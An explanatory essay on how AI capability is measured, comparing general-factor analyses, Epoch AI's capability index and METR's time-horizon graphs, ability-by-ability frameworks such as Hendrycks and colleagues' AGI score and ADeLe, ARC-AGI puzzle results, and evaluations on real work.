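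Seven models per period is few, and specialisation isn't the only possible cause of the fall in g. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, shared by all five benchmarks, and a part specific to that benchmark. If the general part has a variance of 9 and each specific part has a variance of 1, the benchmarks correlate at 0.9 and the first component's share is 92%. Suppose the next group of models is half as spread out in general ability but no more specialised. The variance of the general part falls to 2.25, the correlation to 0.69 and the share to 75%. A period in which several labs released similarly good models could therefore produce a similar fall. Krakauer also gives a figure of 64% for models released after September 2024, but it is based on four models, and he accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

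As another sign of specialisation, he reports that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative after he removed the general component, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models that are better at one thing get worse at another. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because his general component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. What is left for each model must add up to about zero, and with five benchmarks this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. It is more informative that competition maths still correlated positively with PhD-level science, and grade-school arithmetic with short coding problems.

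### Adding people to the table

All of these studies compare models with other models, so none of them can show whether AI has the same profile of strengths and weaknesses as people.

| | Visual puzzles | Expert science |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 40 |
| Model B | 30 | 60 |
| Model C | 50 | 80 |
| Person | 90 | 20 |

The three models' scores correlate perfectly, so one number per model describes all the differences between them. Adding one person changes the correlation to −0.38. No single scale can order all four, because the person scores higher than every model on puzzles and lower than every model on science.

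Average people get 77% on ARC-AGI and almost 100% on a test of visual physics. On the hardest GPQA questions, people with or working towards PhDs in other fields score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, doing worse than people on the first two tests and better on GPQA. The ECI equation can't fit both patterns, since whoever has the higher C should score higher on every benchmark.

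In September 2026, researchers extended the ECI to deal with this. They gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one, and included nine groups of people as test-takers alongside the models. The groups, or tiers, range from average people to committees of experts, and include two tiers of high-school students. In simplified form, the expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + a₃A₃ + a₄A₄ − d)

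A₁ to A₄ are the test-taker's abilities, a₁ to a₄ are how much the benchmark depends on each, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score that guessing would earn, such as 0.25 on an exam with four options per question. Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a weakest-link version, in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

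They named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, visual physics | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA science questions, chemistry and biology tests, FrontierMath | Above all nine tiers |
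| Agentic Capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run them on the best models |

If recent trends continue, the best models will match domain experts on Fluid Intelligence by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028, and will pass committees of experts on Agentic Capabilities by mid-2027. On the science axis, every model since 2023 is above the human tiers, including models that nobody would have trusted to do research. The researchers say scores on this axis reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. For example, a model has read about all of chemistry, including the parts that a chemist with a PhD doesn't know well.

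The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than a single index did. This is good evidence that one axis isn't enough once the table includes people, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four axes or that these are the right ones. Only 6% of the table's cells have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes.

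The researchers therefore added two assumptions. One is that new releases in a model family are likely to be better than old ones. The other is that higher human tiers, such as experts, are at least as good on every axis as lower ones, such as skilled generalists. The second assumption is reasonable for most of these tests, but it partly assumes Spearman's finding and rules out finding that experts are worse than generalists at some things.

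Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six while fitting the scores equally well. In the six, the best models are probably above average people on Fluid Intelligence. In the four, they are still below average people, though they will soon pass every human tier on Agentic Capabilities. The data therefore don't establish whether AI has passed the average person at abstract puzzles.

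Better data on human performance would help more than further statistical analysis. The human score for visual physics comes from three volunteers. One of the human scores for hard maths comes from a single computer science student who doesn't especially like maths, and another comes from a single student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. None of the three benchmarks that best define the agentic axis has a human score, so the comparison with people on that axis relies on other benchmarks and on the assumed order of the tiers.

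A more direct comparison also found that people and models have different weaknesses. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and 11 people a memory game in which they open boxes to look for hidden tokens. People made most of their mistakes because they forgot which boxes they had opened, and they were almost perfect when they had a record of their moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the images, although the text added no information. Across this and two other tests, eight of the ten models struggled with different conditions than people did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on which conditions were hard about as well as people agreed with each other. Despite these differences between people and models, the same paper found a single general factor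 among 156 models. The ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be better with images.

Models can therefore differ from one another mainly along one line, while people are off that line in several directions. This makes the general factor less useful than it seems for choosing between the blob and the star. It does count against a star whose notches never fill, at least for abilities with benchmarks, because better models have usually been better at their weak subjects too. But a correlation doesn't depend on how fast each score rises. If models gained one point at puzzles for every ten at science, the correlation would still be perfect, and AI could be far ahead of people at science for many years before it caught up at puzzles.

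Factor analysis also can't detect abilities in which the models don't differ. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) shows that the choice of benchmarks and the variation among models limit how many dimensions researchers can find. If every model scored 20% on a benchmark that involved counting where lines cross, the scores would have no variance, so they wouldn't correlate with other scores or affect the general factor. The analysis could reveal this shared weakness only if the data also included someone without it.

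## Why the same progress can be drawn as a steady line or a steep curve

Forecasters track AI progress by plotting a measure of capability against models' release dates. On Epoch AI's graph, the ECI of the best models climbs in a nearly straight line, with a slight upward bend in 2024. The other popular graph comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. It plots the length of software task that AI can complete, and on a linear axis the curve stays almost flat for years and then rises steeply. The Indian Express described METR's graph as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. The two graphs include many of the same models, but people may expect steady improvement if they have seen only Epoch AI's and explosive improvement if they have seen only METR's.

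### What the numbers on an axis can mean

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps, so warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same change as warming from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, has equal steps and a true zero. Kelvin starts at absolute zero, which puts 10°C at about 283 and 20°C at about 293, so 20°C is only 3.5% hotter.

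Exam scores are an ordinal measure of ability. The number of right answers is on a ratio scale, so six is 50% more than four, but that doesn't mean the student with six is 50% better at maths. The difference in ability between students who score four and six may also be larger or smaller than the difference between students who score eight and ten.

In the EA Forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem. To decide whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall", people need an axis on which each step represents the same amount of capability, and he thinks nobody has one. A test result is a rough guide to the skill tested, and that skill is a rough guide to what people care about. Rough guides are good enough for ranking. Faster footballers tend to be better, for example,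 but one who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's measure seems to avoid the problem, because time has equal steps and a true zero. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed, though it has to estimate the human time for some tasks. Then an AI agent attempts each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, explains that the researchers fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. Lewis writes the curve as

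P(success) = σ(α · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, α determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an example from December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%, which is nearly 11 times shorter. The curve relating success rate to task length is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it also implies a 20% chance of success on tasks of about 52 hours, nearly 11 times longer than the 50% horizon.

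An AI can reliably complete some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

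In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed harder tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours on the old ones unreliable.

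### Linear and logarithmic axes

A linear axis gives each extra hour the same height, while a logarithmic axis gives each doubling the same height, so anything that doubles at a steady rate becomes a straight line on it. The table uses estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Both axes have Opus 4.5 at the top. The linear axis starts at zero, but the logarithmic axis can't include zero, so it starts at GPT-4.

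| Model | 50% horizon, minutes | Doublings since GPT-4 | Height on linear axis | Height on logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 0 | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 | 4.1 | 19% | 63% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 | 5.1 | 38% | 78% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 | 5.9 | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 | 6.5 | 100% | 100% |

On the linear axis, the advance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 is more than four times as big as the advance from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the same measurements are plotted on the logarithmic axis, it is only about 60% as big.

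### Two graphs of much the same data

The ECI graph looks like METR's graph drawn on a logarithmic axis. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noticed that a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report about OpenAI's research, gives two estimates of how fast the index is rising. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025, using an internal version of the index. At five points per doubling, those rates imply that time horizons double every 4.3 or 3.7 months. METR's figure is 3.6 months. The match may be partly luck, because five points per doubling is only approximate, but a straight line on the ECI graph clearly corresponds to a steep curve on METR's graph when the axis is linear.

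Lewis found the same pattern within METR's results. He plotted the percentage of tasks that each model completed, and the graph looked very much like the graph of horizons on a logarithmic axis. Each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about six percentage points. A model that goes from completing 50% of the tasks to 68% therefore seems only moderately better when judged by its score, even though its horizon is about eight times longer.

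This relationship is an empirical finding about the tasks, since METR timed people separately and the times could have turned out differently. Lewis suggests that it arises because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. He could answer a question from the 12-times table much faster than a child who hasn't memorised it, but he would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a maths PhD student could do quickly. METR's own engineers also completed some tasks from their work on METR's code about ten times faster than the contractors who set the human times, though few people would conclude that the engineers are ten times more capable.

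He then considers what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. He puts the horizon at 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 426-minute increase would make this one update a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which he finds absurd.

Someone replying to Lewis's post objects that a straight line on the index already means exponential improvement. This is partly right, because each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount. Odds have a true zero, and doubling them means the same thing at any level. But these are the odds of getting benchmark questions right. A model that beats another on a coding benchmark 999 times out of 1,000 isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding, because it might be only slightly better each time.

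Lewis admits that his case depends on intuition. Our eyes and ears compress large differences in light and sound, and our sense of progress might do the same. If so, the steep curve would be the accurate one. Lewis shows that a horizon isn't automatically an amount of capability, but he doesn't establish that the logarithm of the horizon is one.

### How assumptions set the size of the ECI's steps

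Another problem with the index is that the benchmarks don't determine the size of its steps. Epoch AI has to assume a link function, the curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score, and it uses the logistic curve. This makes going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark about 1.9 times as big an advance as going from 27% to 50% on the same benchmark. If the link were a straight line, the gain from 88% to 98% would be less than half as big as the gain from 27% to 50%.

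Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve (the R² values were 0.868 and 0.864, and which curve had the higher one depends on the version). He thinks the choice mostly affects small gaps between models, not the overall picture. Even replacing each model's index with its rank produces a similar graph, with a correlation of about 0.97.

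Ranks, however, are a poor measure of speed. A company that releases one big improvement raises the top rank by one, but if it divides the same improvement into 100 small releases, it raises the top rank by 100. Lewis worries that the supply of benchmarks affects the ECI in a similar way. People design benchmarks to distinguish current models from each other and from slightly better ones, so the tests change along with the models.

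He found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. Epoch AI's calculation allows for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, but it assumes that every curve has the same basic shape. If the shapes differ, a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. The newer benchmarks also concentrate on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. At about the same time, companies began releasing "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. The index's upward bend in 2024 might therefore partly reflect tests that suited the new models better.

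METR's graph bends at about the same time, but Lewis thinks this could have the same cause, so it may not be independent confirmation. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single actions, and most of the others require many steps. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 points on a one-step task and by 25 points, from 35% to 60%, on a ten-step task. Steady progress would therefore produce a faster rise in scores once models had mastered the short tasks, and the trend does bend at about that point.

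Combining the two kinds of task can make a model's time horizon fall when its results improve. When someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had failed, its time horizon fell by about 25%. Failing short tasks flattens the fitted curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Correcting the failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

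The acceleration could still be real. Reasoning models may have been a big advance, and the index may have correctly adjusted for the sharper benchmarks. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML showed no acceleration, which fits his explanation, but it is only one benchmark. Even so, the agreement between the two graphs is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, because the same change in testing could have steepened both.

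The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

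### What the graphs are good for

A reply to Lewis says that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. METR doesn't treat its graph as a measure of intelligence. It warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The human completion times it uses are for people new to a project, who work more slowly than people who know it well. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, although it has found similar exponential trends in other fields.

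Within those limits, the graph is useful. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that ordinary benchmarks are poor for long-range forecasting because nobody has yet written tests hard enough for future models. Task length puts GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same scale as models that write complex programs. It also has a practical meaning that an ECI score of 150 lacks.

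Forecasters can also check their predictions against measured time horizons. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January median. The comparison is rough because the figure comes from different tasks, but her January forecast looks better than she thought in March.

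*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November. The forecast could still come true in 2027.

An accurate forecast of time horizons on a test is less informative about work outside that test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used the ECI to estimate the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. The estimates were 33 times longer than the tasks AI completed at that rate in OpenAI's own research, and 41 times longer than those at Google. Forecasts in practical units such as hours therefore need to describe the work being measured.

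Lewis would rather judge AI's importance by economic measures, such as revenue and unemployment, because people already know why they matter. Revenue also has equal steps and a true zero, but that doesn't make it safe to extend a revenue trend forever. A reply under his post points out that, if current growth continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

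### Which claims the axes support

The claim that a model is better than last year's is the easiest to defend because it only requires ranking the two, and the ranking is the same on the linear and logarithmic graphs. Comparisons between models released close together are less certain. For example, METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 ranged from 170 to 729 minutes, which includes GPT-5's 214 minutes.

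Neither graph supports the claim that AI is "twice as capable." Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the length of software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. A score of 150 on the ECI isn't twice a score of 75, because Epoch AI chose the scale's zero point for convenience. The school-age labels on Aschenbrenner's chart don't support the claim either, because they are in order but the distances between them aren't measured.

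Any steady exponential gets steeper on a linear axis, so the word "accelerating" needs more care. On a logarithmic axis, acceleration means that the doublings are coming faster. METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, so it is fair to say that time horizons on these kinds of task are growing faster, with some doubt about how much of the change comes from the tasks. The claim that AI capability in general is accelerating goes further, because it requires measuring capability in equal units.

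This matters for judging whether AI is speeding up its own development, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of better AI, possibly less than a year away.

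If a point at the top of the index represented only half as much real improvement as a point lower down, the 1.9-fold acceleration would disappear. There is no particular reason to expect exactly that distortion, but the index can't rule it out. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. METR also drew on interviews and internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Measurements in ordinary units, such as the time a particular kind of research project takes, would better test whether AI is speeding up AI research.

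## Tests that score AI ability by ability

The graphs from Epoch AI and METR give each model a single number. Several groups have instead tried to measure a capability profile by scoring a list of abilities separately. They disagree about which abilities to include, and not all of them have tested real models yet.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They based their list of such an adult's abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch,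 and based their own ten on the rest.

Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. A total of 100 would count as AGI. Graders score by hand, using example questions and the best benchmarks available.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
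| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick the nonsense words out of a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
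| Vision | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4's total was 27% and GPT-5's was 57%. A third of the gain came from vision and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Users work around this by pasting large amounts of text into the context window, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion" because a strong ability is compensating for a missing one. They point out that a model could score 90% in total and still be badly handicapped without long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

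*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the team, later went through GPT-5's gaps one at a time. It argued that ordinary engineering could probably close most of them, but that memory storage needed a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model without memory storage can't score more than 90%, so these are largely forecasts about memory. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

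### Scales for what a task demands

You can't tell from a reasoning score of 7 out of 10 which reasoning problems a model will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by scoring the questions as well as the models. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales, each with a written guide for rating how demanding a question is, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

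Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. For example, ten easy sums in one question give a model more chances to make a mistake than one sum would, although the arithmetic is no harder.

A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues then compared the ratings with the answers of 15 models. On each scale, a model succeeds less often as the demand rises, and its ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. METR defines its time horizon in the same way, but with one scale instead of 18. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is higher than the model's ability on that scale. Unlike ECI scores, these scores don't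 change when researchers add or remove other models.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether a given model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1. The ADeLe Team reported an average across the 15 models of about 0.82 for new questions from tasks the program was trained on and 0.80 for tasks it was not trained on.

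The small drop is good evidence that the scales capture something about why models fail. But the program learned from each model's own answers, so these figures don't show how well someone could predict failures using only the 18 ability scores.

The profiles also suggest that different ways of developing a model improve different abilities. Larger models scored higher mainly on knowledge, while models that reasoned before answering scored higher on logic, maths and understanding other minds.

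The scales also cast doubt on profiles that rely on the names of benchmarks. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to test with the ones they did test, and found no overlap for nine.

### Plans and expert ratings

Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, has ten faculties drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are building blocks, such as attention, learning and memory, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. The framework includes profiles of three hypothetical systems but none of a real one. Burnell and colleagues thought existing benchmarks weren't good enough, especially for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking). In March 2026, Google launched a contest to build the missing tests.

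The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published AI capability scales in June 2025. Experts judge which level AI has reached on each scale, rather than calculating it from test results. The ADeLe Team considers its own method more robust but accepts that the OECD's is simpler and may suit policymakers. Expert ratings can also cover abilities that nobody has a good test for, but other people can't check the ratings by rerunning a test.

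The frameworks disagree even about basic abilities. In Hendrycks and colleagues' test, working memory and speed together make up a fifth of the total score. Without them, GPT-5 would have scored 62.5% instead of 57%. Zhou and colleagues left both out because they thought these human categories revealed little about AI. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. The ADeLe Team found that the initial list of abilities doesn't matter much for predicting results, as long as researchers can test which abilities are relevant. The list matters more for an AGI score, because nobody can check the weights against results.

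### Whether profiles are becoming more even

GPT-5's scores are more uneven than GPT-4's in absolute terms but less uneven relative to their average. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores grew from 8 points to 10, and the standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1. But the average score more than doubled, so the standard deviation fell from about 100% of the average to 55%. The number of zero scores also fell from four to one.

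Because scores are capped, the scale will make later models look more even, even if their strengths keep growing. GPT-5 already has full marks in maths and in reading and writing, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis couldn't score higher in maths. Only the weaker scores can still rise. The test is therefore useful for judging whether AI will cover the whole human circle, but it can't measure how far the spikes extend beyond it. The jaggedness index has the same problem when it clips high scores.

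The profiles from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues only cover models up to 2025. For 2026, there is better evidence about particular abilities that used to be weak.

### Puzzles and memory

The designers of the ARC-AGI benchmarks look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that for ARC-AGI-2, they kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, reports that the 2025 winner scored 24.0%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

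ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced still pictures with small games that come without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that no leading model scored above 1% at launch. People had solved all 135 games. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the model had scored 99.9%. It needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

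| Model and month of result (2026) | Standard test | Test that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | |

The scoring rule makes the rise look steeper. On each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A model can score very low either because it can't solve the game or because it takes many more moves than a person.

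Much of the weakness was also a problem with memory. The standard test lets a model carry forward notes but discards its reasoning after each move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI ran its own test, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material. François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, accepted such settings as fair if they weren't designed for the benchmark and all customers could use them. A low score on the standard test can therefore come from the way testers connect the model to the game.

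Remembering earlier moves in a game is much easier than remembering last weekend's conversation, so these results don't show that the zero for long-term storage would now be higher. The score may depend on what counts as part of the AI. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won a prize for giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and letting it search that record using code. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this another contortion. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and would presumably count the record. Although people also use notebooks, someone who relied on one for everything since last week would still have a serious memory problem.

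It's also unclear how much of the improvement carries over to other puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but Anthropic developed it after the format became public and may have trained it on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with one on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This suggests that the July jump on ARC-AGI-3 came partly from targeted work on that kind of puzzle. However, this is evidence about only one model, and GPT-6 Astra's much higher score came later.

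ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. Models will probably do badly on it at first, because designers make each new test hard for current AI. A series of such tests will keep revealing weaknesses even if fewer remain, so the series alone can't show that AI is still as uneven as before.

### Creativity in and out of science

Unevenness can also appear within a single ability. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, a May 2026 study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, tested 30 versions of 19 models on 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Each model kept proposing ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of valid ideas. The researchers compared these scores with the models' scores on a similar test of general creativity.

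The correlation between general and scientific creativity was 0.76, close to the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks. The two kinds of creativity are therefore about as strongly correlated as other AI abilities. The researchers emphasise the exceptions, such as OpenAI models that improved at general creativity but levelled off on the scientific questions.

The number of ideas also varied more from question to question for the better models, partly because a model that averages three ideas can't fall far below its average. The differences between fields are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed matter physics but less well on nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. A single score for creativity, or even for scientific creativity, wouldn't show these differences.

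Combinations of models scored higher than their members alone, which suggests that one model's strengths can partly make up for another's weaknesses. Some combinations also used more computing power, which helped individual models too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, averaged about 18 ideas per question normally and 31 to 35 with extended thinking. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier and counted ideas without checking whether any would work in a laboratory.

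### Human categories and real jobs

A test that isolates one ability in people may measure a different one in AI. Khoja and Hiscott give the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. The top models of 2025 did worse than most people when they were shown the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when they were given written descriptions of the same puzzles. Enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles also lowered models' scores, although the logic was the same and people would hardly notice the difference. GPT-5 may therefore have lost some of its points for reasoning because of poor vision.

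A list of human abilities leaves out skills that only machines have, and Burnell and colleagues think it probably also includes some abilities that don't matter for AI. A profile based on such a list would still show whether AI could do what people do.

Even an accurate profile of a model's abilities may be a poor predictor of how well it does a job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing their ten areas in advance, which stops a developer from passing by picking favourable ones. But it points out that their definition doesn't require a model's skills to carry over to new conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues say companies still have to test a system on the work they want it to do.

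Within a single profession, AI's success can vary in ways that are hard to explain with broad abilities. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates that AI agents working alone succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. All three jobs require technical knowledge, reasoning and planning, so a manager couldn't have used high scores for those abilities to decide which job to hand over.

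## Evaluations of AI on real work

Several groups have tested AI on real jobs rather than separate abilities. Some asked experienced workers to rate AI's answers, some compared AI's work with projects that clients had paid for, and OpenAI measured how often agents finished tasks for its own researchers. The results range from 0% to almost 80% and can vary greatly even within one profession.

### Waves and tides

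*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, compares two metaphors for AI progress. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, AI gradually gets better at almost everything at once.

They distinguish sudden from gradual improvement by how fast AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, only a narrow band of task lengths separates the tasks AI can do from the ones it can't. A better model shifts that band toward longer tasks, and some tasks that were too long suddenly become feasible. If the success rate falls slowly, a better model raises it by a few percentage points at all task lengths.

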